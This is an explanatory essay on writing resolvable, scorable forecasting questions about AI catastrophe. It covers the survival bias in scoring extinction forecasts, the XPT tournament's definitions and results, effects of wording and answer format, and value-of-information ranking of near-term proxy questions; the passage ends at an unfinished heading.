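# Designing forecasting questions about AI catastrophe that can be resolved and scored

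## Why forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot be scored in the usual way

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing the available evidence, rather than by extrapolating from a series of past numbers. A forecasting question names an event and a deadline. It also has resolution criteria, the written rule for what counts as yes or no and on whose evidence, and a resolver, the person, panel or data source that applies the rule. Once the question is resolved, anyone can compare the forecasts with the outcome. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, traces formal scoring to a 1950 paper by Brier on weather forecasts. Weather suits the method well because forecasters learn the outcome the next day and have a new question every day.

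The usual way of scoring forecasts works poorly for AI catastrophe. People want answers to ultimate questions, meaning questions about the catastrophic or long-run outcome itself, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, jzima (2017) posted a more general question covering extinction from any cause, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* It opened in November 2017 and resolves in January 2100. About 1,800 people have answered, and the crowd's forecast is 1%. Nobody can yet tell whether that is a good forecast, and if humans do go extinct, nobody will be left to score it.

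### How a forecast earns a score

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a forecaster puts 70% on a company releasing a new model by December. If the release happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it does not, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 the mark of no skill in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026). (Some authors double the formula, so that the same person gets 0.5.)

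The square is there for a reason. Let p be what the forecaster believes and q what they report. Their expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster has no control over the last term, and the first vanishes only when q equals p, so the forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability they believe. A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. Some plausible-looking formulas lack it, such as the linear score, which managers still use according to *Forecasting*. It credits the forecaster with the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes 70% and reports q expects a score of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which rises with q, so they do best by claiming 100%.

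Proper scoring rules can also be used to rank forecasters. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that, under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who has extra information and uses it well can expect a better score than one without it. Over a few hundred questions, average scores separate good forecasters from lucky ones. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, earn the name this way.

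A prediction market does the same job with money. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 30 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying one, and buying pushes the price up. The price therefore settles near the traders' pooled estimate, and others can read it as a probability. The market still needs a resolver. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) points out that the ordinary design pays people according to how close their predictions came to an outcome that someone can verify.

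### Why a company would ask its own staff

Employees often know things that do not reach their managers. Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) gives the example of a deadline that the people doing the work know to be unrealistic. An engineer who doubts that a deadline will be met or that a safeguard will hold may have good reasons not to tell a manager. Forecasting anonymously removes most of the risk of being candid, and being scored gives the engineer a reason to be accurate too.

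There is decent evidence that prediction markets within firms work on ordinary business questions. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials conglomerate, and found that the markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than those of the firms' own experts. They also found an optimism bias at Google, which would be worrying if the questions were about the firm's own accidents.

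Dan Schwarz built Google's second internal prediction market, on which about 15,000 employees had placed bets by late 2022. The market was six months into a contest on large language models when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz recalls that most employees close to the technology were much less surprised than management. He also reports that Anthropic announced an internal prediction market in the summer of 2024, with a focus on decision-makers. An AI developer has an obvious use for such a market on catastrophic risk, since its staff see the systems first. But the market depends on scoring to keep its forecasts disciplined, and scoring fails in three ways when the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

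### Nobody collects after extinction

Suppose a forecaster believes that the risk of extinction by 2100 is 3%, and is right. (*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a collection of Metaculus forecasts, gave a similar figure in September 2023, 3.39%, for AI killing at least 95% of humanity.) If an outside observer could read the scores whatever happened, reporting 3% would give the best expected score. But people can read the scores only if humanity survives, and then the outcome is always "no". A report of q then gets a Brier score of q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q is zero.

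| Reported risk | Expected Brier score if someone reads it in every world | Brier score if only survivors read it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0300 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0295 | 0.0001 |
| 3% (honest) | 0.0291 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.0340 | 0.0100 |

If a forecaster believes there is a 3% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and forecasts could be scored whatever happened, reporting 3% would have an expected Brier score 0.0009 better than reporting 0%. But forecasts can be scored only if people survive, and in that case reporting 0% scores better by the same 0.0009. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is harsher but doesn't solve the problem. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it ranges from zero at best to minus infinity for a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of zero. That infinite penalty would normally deter people from reporting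 0%, but here it applies only if the catastrophe happens, when nobody is left to impose it.

A forecaster who cares only about the score will report the probability of the event *given that someone survives to do the scoring*. The size of the distortion depends on how likely the catastrophe is to leave no one who can resolve the question. If half of the feared catastrophes would leave someone who can, the score-maximising report for a 3% risk is about 1.5%. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the distortion may be slight. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* makes a similar point about markets, arguing that many existential risks are survivable or would take time to kill everyone, and that traders could meanwhile trade tickets to refuges, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson.

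Prediction markets have the same problem, and there it also affects prices on related questions. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* illustrates this with a die. A contract pays $1 on a roll of 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 cancels the bet and returns the stake. The chance of winning is one half, but the break-even price is 60 cents, because three of the five rolls that count are winners. Extinction has the same effect as the 1, so the break-even price of any contract is the probability of its event given no extinction before the contract expires. For a contract on extinction itself, that price is zero, because anyone who bets on "no" will never have to pay out. The post suggests that this is a large part of why the big real-money markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, list no such contract.

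For questions that are only related to extinction, the size of the error depends on how far away the deadline is. The post's example assumes a 3% chance of extinction from AI within the year, falling to 0.2% if China invades Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A contract on the invasion that would otherwise cost 9 cents should then cost 9.27 cents. If the chance of extinction before the deadline is 0.1%, the distortion of any question is at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The survival problem makes forecasts of whether AI will cause extinction almost impossible to score, but it hardly affects a question that resolves next spring, unless that question is about something extremely unlikely.

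It is not clear how many forecasters exploit this. One Metaculus commenter recommended entering the lowest possible probability on the extinction question, but called the advice half a joke. In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a reply objected that by 2100 the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, the site gone, or the points of no interest to them. Another participant put the chance that the forecaster would be alive, the site working, and the points still of interest at about one in 10,000. That seems a fair answer to the joke, but it also means that the points don't reward honest forecasts either.

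### The answer comes decades late

Delay would be a problem even if survival were certain. Forecasters cannot learn from a score that arrives in 2100, employers cannot use it to decide whom to listen to, and developers cannot use it to decide whether to release a model this year. Delay also distorts prices in prediction markets, because traders want compensation for locking up their money. According to *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, they want at least the risk-free rate of interest.

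Delayed feedback may make the forecasts themselves worse. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for forecasting tournaments on threats to humanity, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) report that in Tetlock's early geopolitical tournaments, accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", people attached to one big theory, when they forecast five years ahead in their own field. Tetlock argued that distant feedback weakens accountability and lets people favor their theory over the data. Staff at an AI developer who hold strong views about AI risk, in either direction, seem likely to make the same mistake.

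A warning is more useful, however, if it leaves time to act. Karger and colleagues sketch the trade-off between lead time and accuracy by multiplying two curves. The value of lead time grows with the horizon, while short-run accuracy is multiplied by d raised to the square root of the number of years. If d is 0.75, about 24% of short-run accuracy is left at 25 years, and forecasts are most useful 5 to 10 years out. If d is 0.9, 59% is left, and forecasts are most useful 20 to 40 years out. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that these curves are guesses. No tournament has run long enough to measure d for questions of this kind, so the sketch is better evidence that the most useful horizon depends heavily on d than of what that horizon is.

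### A rare event leaves little to score

Suppose humanity reaches 2100, someone is available to resolve the question, and people still care about the result. Two forecasters had given catastrophe probabilities of 1% and 3%, and the answer is "no". They had assigned that answer 99% and 97% respectively, so the evidence favours the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. An observer who began with even odds between the two would end at 50.5% to 49.5%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 147 such answers in a row on independent questions of the same kind, but there is only one twenty-first century to observe.

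Brier scores are just as uninformative. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 3% score 0.0001 and 0.0009, a difference of 0.0008. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an ordinary event that then happens differ by 0.09, more than a hundred times as much. The lower forecast also scores better whenever the question resolves "no", even if the higher one was more accurate. So even if someone always survived to resolve the question, the lower forecast would usually win.

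The difficulty remains even when forecasters disagree widely. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* at one point had 44 forecasters with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%, so some of them must have given very high probabilities. Yet a "no" would favor a forecast of 1% over one of 20% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.24.

Small probabilities are also hard to state. People tend to overweight a tiny chance when a question draws attention to it and ignore it otherwise, so a reported 1% may be largely a result of being asked. Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring partly because it distinguishes better between small probabilities. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get nearly identical Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.9998, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. This helps with rare events that leave survivors,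 but it changes little for extinction, because the rule separates the two forecasts sharply only if the event happens, and nobody would then be left to score them.

Some scholars would penalize underestimates of catastrophe more heavily than overestimates, because a missed catastrophe is so much worse than a false alarm. Karger and colleagues disagree. They argue that policymakers should account for this asymmetry when they act on the forecast, and that building it into the score would confuse forecasters and undermine the exercise's credibility. They seem right, at least for a developer's internal use. Once staff have a reason to inflate their forecasts, a reported 5% no longer reflects what they believe, and management has an excuse to discount it.

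### Rigour against relevance

Together, the three obstacles create what Karger and colleagues call the rigour-relevance trade-off. The question of who will win baseball's World Series is rigorous, because the answer is easy to check, but it has no bearing on AI risk. Whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 is highly relevant, but no one can score that question in time, or perhaps at all. Whether an AI system will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030 falls in between, because it is easy to settle but people can dispute its link to catastrophe. Critics of the early forecasting tournaments complained that organisers had drifted towards rigorous but trivial questions.

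Better wording does not remove the trade-off between how much a question matters and how well it resolves. Even with flawless resolution criteria, a question about human extinction could not be scored. Karger and colleagues therefore propose a portfolio in which some questions resolve cleanly but may not be relevant, and others clearly matter but resolve badly or never. One of their examples concerns AI disrupting white-collar work by about 2040. In 2015, experts nominated three early warning signs for this outcome, having been asked to choose signs that correlated closely with it but not with each other. Karger and colleagues concede that no one knows how quickly such correlations weaken over time. There was also no objective check that the experts had chosen well.

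Researchers and bettors have found four ways round the trade-off, none of them complete:

- A proxy question resolves soon, and people ask it because its answer should shift belief about the ultimate question; McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, had experts generate such questions for AI risk.
- A conditional question asks how probable the ultimate outcome would be if some nearer event happened, so that readers know in advance how far to move when it does.
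- Payment arranged in advance puts money in the pessimist's hands while there is still time to spend it, as in the end-of-the-world bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that readers of Econlib (2017) picked apart.
- Organisers can also score forecasters against other forecasters, either by asking one group to predict another's answers or, as Srinivasan and colleagues propose, by paying traders according to a later forecast in the same market.

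## Defining the catastrophic outcome

The ultimate question needs precise wording, even though nobody will score it in time, because it determines which proxy questions are worth asking. McCaslin and colleagues therefore defined the outcome before asking anyone for warning signs. Their ultimate question was whether the human population would fall below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. One warning sign from their interviews was AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections or housing. Superforecasters rated it the second most informative about extinction, behind a question on AI causing large-scale deaths. If the ultimate question had been about humans losing control, these two might well have ranked in the opposite order.

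Public debate about AI catastrophe lacks a shared definition of the outcome. A person's "p(doom)" is their probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm when millions of people discovered that AI researchers were quoting figures of 10%, 20% or more. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* collects such figures and cautions against comparing them directly, because the deadlines, conditions and meanings of "doom" vary. For example, a figure of 10% may be the chance of extinction by 2100, or the chance of a permanent loss of human control if someone builds a superhuman system.

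### The XPT's definitions and forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI, while the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on threats to humanity in general. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' arguments. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. For questions about dates after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

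The XPT had two catastrophic outcomes:

- A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans died within five years.
- Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 humans were left.

For AI to count as the cause, the XPT used a "but for" test: the outcome would not have happened but for AI.

Both thresholds are demanding. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. Extinction is harder still, because people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive most disasters. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these medians for AI:

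| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The definition of the outcome affects the median forecast for 2100 almost as much as the choice of forecasters. The superforecasters' median is 5.6 times as high for catastrophe as for extinction, and the experts' is 4 times as high. The experts' median is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction.

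Shared definitions did not produce agreement, however. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Track records cannot settle which median to trust either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. The samples were also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The medians are best read as the views of these participants under these definitions.

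### Deaths or loss of control

Deaths are easy to count in principle, but many people who worry about AI fear a wider range of outcomes. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%. He meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which large numbers of people could survive. The XPT had no question about such an outcome. Hadshar's list of the forecasters' main arguments against extinction includes the difficulty of the logistics and the resources needed to kill millions of people in remote places. Those are good reasons to doubt that fewer than 5,000 people would be left, but much weaker reasons to doubt that AI systems could take power from humans. A superforecaster could give 0.38% for extinction and a far higher figure for a takeover without contradiction.

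Loss of control is hard to define in resolution criteria. McCaslin and colleagues defined it for their warning sign with numerical thresholds, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A question about permanent loss of control would need much higher thresholds. It would also need a test of permanence, which nobody could apply by the deadline. It seems better to ask about deaths and loss of control separately, because a single answer to a question that joins them with "or" doesn't show which of the two the forecaster expects.

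### What counts as caused by AI

A "but for" test is broad. If terrorists release a pathogen they could not have designed without a chatbot's help, AI counts as a cause, even though people chose to kill. A nuclear war that began as a dispute over chip factories might count too. McCaslin and colleagues' phrase, "a proximate cause", requires AI to be close to the deaths in the causal chain, though not to be the only cause.

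The "but for" test can also miss cases that most people would include. If AI-controlled weapons killed a billion people in a war that would have killed a billion anyway, then on a strict reading AI did not cause those deaths. Resolvers also cannot check what would have happened without AI. Developers may find it more useful to distinguish people misusing a system from a system acting against its operators, because the safeguards differ. The "but for" test does not separate these cases, so a developer who wants the distinction has to ask a further question.

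### The deadline

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction was then 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the AI experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger came from when these superforecasters thought extinction might happen.

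The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives a more dramatic example. Among its 22 participants, the median forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by roughly 20 percentage points between those skeptical and those concerned about AI. The institute then asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, which included major population declines and very low well-being as well as extinction. The skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, took this to mean that the two groups disagree strongly about timing. He may be right, but the institute changed both the deadline and the outcome, so the result cannot show how much each change narrowed the gap.

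An early deadline is more useful for a developer's planning, but it makes the probabilities so small that people judge them badly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million. Asking for several dates at once, as the XPT did, at least shows whether a forecaster who gives a low probability thinks AI is safe or expects it to develop slowly.

### Letting a panel decide

Some outcomes have no data source that could settle them. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* relied on expert opinion to settle its question about AGI. Its definition requires a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Nobody is likely to test every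 occupation, so experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast whether a majority of LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would ever agree that AGI had arrived. Conditional on agreement, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Combining the medians to include it gives roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not falls between 2050 and 2065.

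A majority rule makes a vague outcome resolvable, but forecasters must then also predict who will be on the panel, how strictly the panellists will read the definition, and whether anyone will still be running the panel in 2090. The same institute had a related problem when it asked experts what share of panellists would pick each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. It first reported the answers as probabilities, then changed the wording after critics objected. If experts are sure that 23% of the panel will pick a scenario, their expected share is 23%, but they see zero chance that a majority will pick it.

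A panel could also judge some catastrophic outcomes, such as whether humans had lost control of an institution or whether AI had caused a disaster that killed a million people, but it could not judge extinction.

### A ladder of thresholds

The XPT's two outcomes are far apart. With a world population of 8 billion, a catastrophe starts at 800 million deaths, while extinction requires the death of 99.99994% of humanity. In a comment under Morris's post, Vasco Grilo suggested asking about death tolls in between. He guessed that many people who forecast "extinction" have in mind losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave at least 800,000 people alive.

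Asking the same people about every threshold is useful because they have to consider their answers together. The XPT superforecasters gave a median probability of 1.83% to a nuclear catastrophe killing over 800 million people by 2050. A different group of superforecasters later gave 1% to a nuclear event killing more than 10 million people by 2045. The second threshold is about 80 times lower, yet its forecast probability is also lower. The forecasts may be consistent, since the groups and dates differed, but neither group had to consider both thresholds.

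Nested thresholds make contradictions visible. Anything that leaves fewer than 5,000 people has also killed more than 95% of them, and anything that kills more than 95% has killed more than 10%. The probabilities must follow the same order:

P(fewer than 5,000 left) ≤ P(more than 95% die) ≤ P(more than 10% die).

Under the XPT's definitions, humanity cannot go extinct by 2100 without a catastrophe, even though the deaths that count toward a catastrophe must occur within five years. If deaths stayed just below the 10% threshold in every five-year period from 2022 and nobody were born, about a fifth of humanity would still be alive in 2100.

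The Metaculus crowd once gave a 1% chance that more than 95% of humans would be killed by 2100 and a 2% chance that humans would go extinct by then, even though the second outcome should imply the first. If those had been market prices, a trader could have bought the 95% contract for 1 cent, sold the extinction contract for 2 cents and kept the difference without risk. The gap may have been small before rounding, but rounding cannot reverse the order of two numbers. Taking medians cannot reverse it either if the same people answer both questions and each of them is consistent. Forecasters may have read "killed" and "go extinct" differently. If they read them the same way, either some of them contradicted themselves or different people answered the two questions.

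An organiser can check for this as the answers come in. Here is an invented forecaster who gives a direct answer for each threshold and is then asked how likely each step would be if the previous one had happened:

| AI causes this by 2100 | Direct answer | Chance given the row above | Answer by multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% die | 4% | – | 4% |
| More than 50% die | 2% | 50% | 2% |
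| More than 95% die | 0.5% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Fewer than 5,000 left | 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The direct estimate of 1% for extinction is inconsistent with the 0.5% above it. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a figure one-twentieth as large as the direct estimate, and lets the forecaster work mostly with numbers like 10% and 50%. The result is consistent but not necessarily accurate. If each of the four estimates is a fifth too low, the final figure is about 59% too low.

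Adding up the estimates for each cause is a looser check. The XPT superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. This is not a contradiction, because medians need not add up and there may be other causes, but it is still worth asking a forecaster with such a gap what explains it. The sum can also exceed the estimate for any cause, because extinction from a pathogen designed with AI may be counted under both AI and pathogens.

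### How wording changes the answers

In 2023, AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, whether or not the question added "within the next 100 years". Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI systems, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should have had the lower answer. Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. The choice of average also matters, since the mean for the 100-year version was 14.4%.

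Surveys of the public vary even more. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, US respondents gave a median probability of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The median in the XPT's public survey was 2%.

The largest known effect comes from the answer format. In the XPT's public survey, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. People who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of 1 in 30 million. Since the examples and the format changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a Forecasting Research Institute employee guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less affected. A commenter replied that even a drop of three orders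 of magnitude among superforecasters would transform the estimates. The XPT did not test the effect on either group.

### Probabilities below 1%

Even skilled forecasters disagree widely about outcomes this extreme. The highest probability that an XPT superforecaster gave for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some gave exactly zero. A median is robust to such a spread, but it hides how little the forecasters agree.

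Odds have both advantages and drawbacks compared with percentages. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how people read numbers, recommends expected frequencies, such as 1 in 1,000, for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But people tend to see a frequency as riskier than the equivalent percentage, and some think 1 in 700 is likelier than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. The first tendency fits the XPT result. If 1 in 1,000 feels large, someone who wants to say "very unlikely" will pick a much smaller probability.

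Morris describes two projects the institute planned. One was to ask people whether a risk is likelier than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. The other was to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. A commenter suggested settling the order of magnitude first, say between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then narrowing it down. These ideas are sensible, but in September 2024 Karger still said that researchers did not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events. A developer could at least measure the problem among its own staff by randomly giving half of them percentages and half odds, with the same examples for both.

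## Choosing near-term questions that would change people's minds

After defining the catastrophe, an organiser can look for proxy questions. Public forecasting sites already host hundreds of questions about AI, and the popular ones are easy to reuse, but their answers may barely change forecasters' estimates of extinction risk. One popular question is whether a large language model will beat a top chess grandmaster by 2028. When McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters how the answer would change their estimates of extinction risk, the average score was zero to two decimal places.

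Asking experts directly what would change their minds led to better questions. Each interview produced a conditional tree, a simple network of near-term events that shows how much each event would change the probability of the outcome in the ultimate question.

### An hour with an expert

The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. Each interview took about an hour and went roughly like this:

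1. The interviewer explains what a conditional tree is and asks for the interviewee's probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.
2. The interviewee names the main forces that could push this probability up or down.
3. The interviewee brainstorms events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise the probability a lot. Each must have at least a 10% chance of happening.
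4. The interviewee picks the best event, or joins several with "and" or "or", and says what the probability of extinction would be if it happened. This event becomes the first node of the tree.
5. They repeat the exercise for one or two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070.

People who expected rapid progress found these dates too late, so the interviewers began letting them choose their own. Interviewees who started with a very high probability of extinction sometimes named events that would lower it instead. There was a $1,000 prize for anyone whose interview led to one of the most informative questions.

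Despite the 10% floor, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, more likely ones. The interviewers also didn't ask how likely each event was, and McCaslin and colleagues say they should have. Anyone copying the method should ask, because a question's value depends heavily on the event's probability.

Interviewees did not have to write resolution criteria. A separate team drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where it would resolve "yes" without the event the expert had in mind, or "no" in spite of it. The team also adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was close to certain. For example, one expert's prompt was that an extinction-level virus is physically possible and that small actors can get the technology to make one. The finished question asks about a panel of experts in virology and synthetic biology. It resolves "yes"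 if, by 2030, both of these are true:

- At least 60% of the panel think that creating a pathogen that could threaten human extinction is possible, or probably will be within 70 years.
- At least 30% think that someone could probably do it for under $5 million within that time.

Superforecasters gave this a 39% chance, so the answer is uncertain. But to get that uncertainty, the team moved away from the expert's worry about what small groups can do. The question is instead about what a panel thinks such groups may be able to do decades from now.

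### Scoring a question before it resolves

The interviews led to 75 questions, and the researchers needed a way to rank them. Call the ultimate outcome U and the event in the proxy question c. A forecaster gives three numbers: P(U), P(c), and P(U|c), which is the probability of U if c happens. The probability of U if c does not happen follows from these:

P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)].

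The value of information (VOI) is how far the forecaster expects the answer to move their belief:

VOI = P(c) KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) KL(P(U|not c), P(U)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome,

KL(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − y)].

If x is the right probability, this is the expected gain in logarithmic score from reporting x instead of y. VOI is therefore how much a forecaster expects learning the answer to the proxy question to improve their score on the ultimate question.

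Someone who puts extinction at one in a million has little uncertainty to remove, so all their VOI figures will be tiny. To compare forecasters, McCaslin and colleagues divide VOI by the entropy of U, which is −P(U) ln P(U) − [1 − P(U)] ln[1 − P(U)]. This entropy is the VOI of a question whose answer reveals whether U happens. The result, called the percentage of maximum VOI, is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the question is expected to remove.

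Here are two invented events for a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 3%, which gives an entropy of 0.1347:

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 0.1% |
| Extinction risk if it happens | 10% | 60% |
| Extinction risk if it does not | 1.25% | 2.94% |
| Contribution of "yes" to VOI | 0.0106 | 0.00144 |
| Contribution of "no" to VOI | 0.0054 | 0.00001 |
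| VOI | 0.0160 | 0.00145 |
| Percentage of maximum VOI | 12% | 1% |

A dramatic but very unlikely warning sign usually makes a poor question. Event B would make the forecaster 20 times as worried, but it makes a much worse question than event A because the answer is "no" in 999 cases out of 1,000, and the forecaster learns almost nothing from that. A "no" on event A would cut the forecaster's estimate of the risk by more than half, and about a third of the question's value comes from that possibility.

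An unlikely event can still make a useful question. One superforecaster in the study put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and the chance of AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of services and civic life at 0.5%. If that happened, the forecaster's extinction estimate would rise to 10%. The question scored 25% of the maximum, because the event accounted for half of this person's total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). For event B the same product is 0.06%, only a fiftieth of that forecaster's 3% total. So before discarding an unlikely event, it is worth multiplying its probability by the risk that would follow and comparing the product with the total risk.

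The probability of the event multiplied by the probability of extinction given the event can't exceed the total probability of extinction, because extinction after the event is only one way extinction could happen. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters' initial answers often broke this rule, so the survey asked them to revise those answers.

In decision theory, "value of information" usually means the expected benefit of making a better choice because you learned something. The score here measures only changes in belief, so a question can score highly without being useful for decisions. For example, its answer could change everyone's estimate of extinction risk without changing anything a developer would do.

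### Which questions scored well

Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction from AI unlikely, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers drew up a shortlist, mostly from the high scorers, and had the same people spend about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI rated random subsets of the shortlist. In a later survey, the superforecasters rated two more interview questions and eight more of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site. These are the average percentages of maximum VOI for some of the questions:

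| Question | Source | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% | – |
| AI shuts many people out of services or civic life | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI for seeking power | Interviews | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
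| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are feasible | Interviews | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI investment but poor signs of safety | Interviews | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI that is both capable and aligned | Interviews | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says it has solved superintelligence alignment | Platforms | 2027 | 0.28% | – |
| A machine matches graduate students in a two-hour exam | Platforms | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

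(An aligned system is one that reliably does what its developers intend.)

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as the popular platform questions (p = .025). For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten platform questions. The platform questions were also less focused on harms from AI, which accounted for 7% of the topic labels the researchers gave them, compared with 20% for the interview questions.

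The comparison is not entirely fair to the platform questions. McCaslin and colleagues note that platforms are not trying to find questions that inform people about extinction. More importantly, most of the interview questions had already been filtered for informativeness, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. As a check, the researchers included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the first round. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best platform questions. So some of the interview questions' ninefold advantage may come from removing weak questions, which an organiser could also do with a list copied from Metaculus. A better test would apply the same filter to both lists.

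The experts ranked the exam question, which came from Metaculus, third out of the 13 they saw. They also found questions resolving by 2030 much less informative than later ones, at an average of 0.63% of the maximum compared with 5.9% (p = .043). This is awkward for a developer because the people most worried about AI expect to learn the least from the questions that will resolve in time to be useful.

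### How much to trust the ranking

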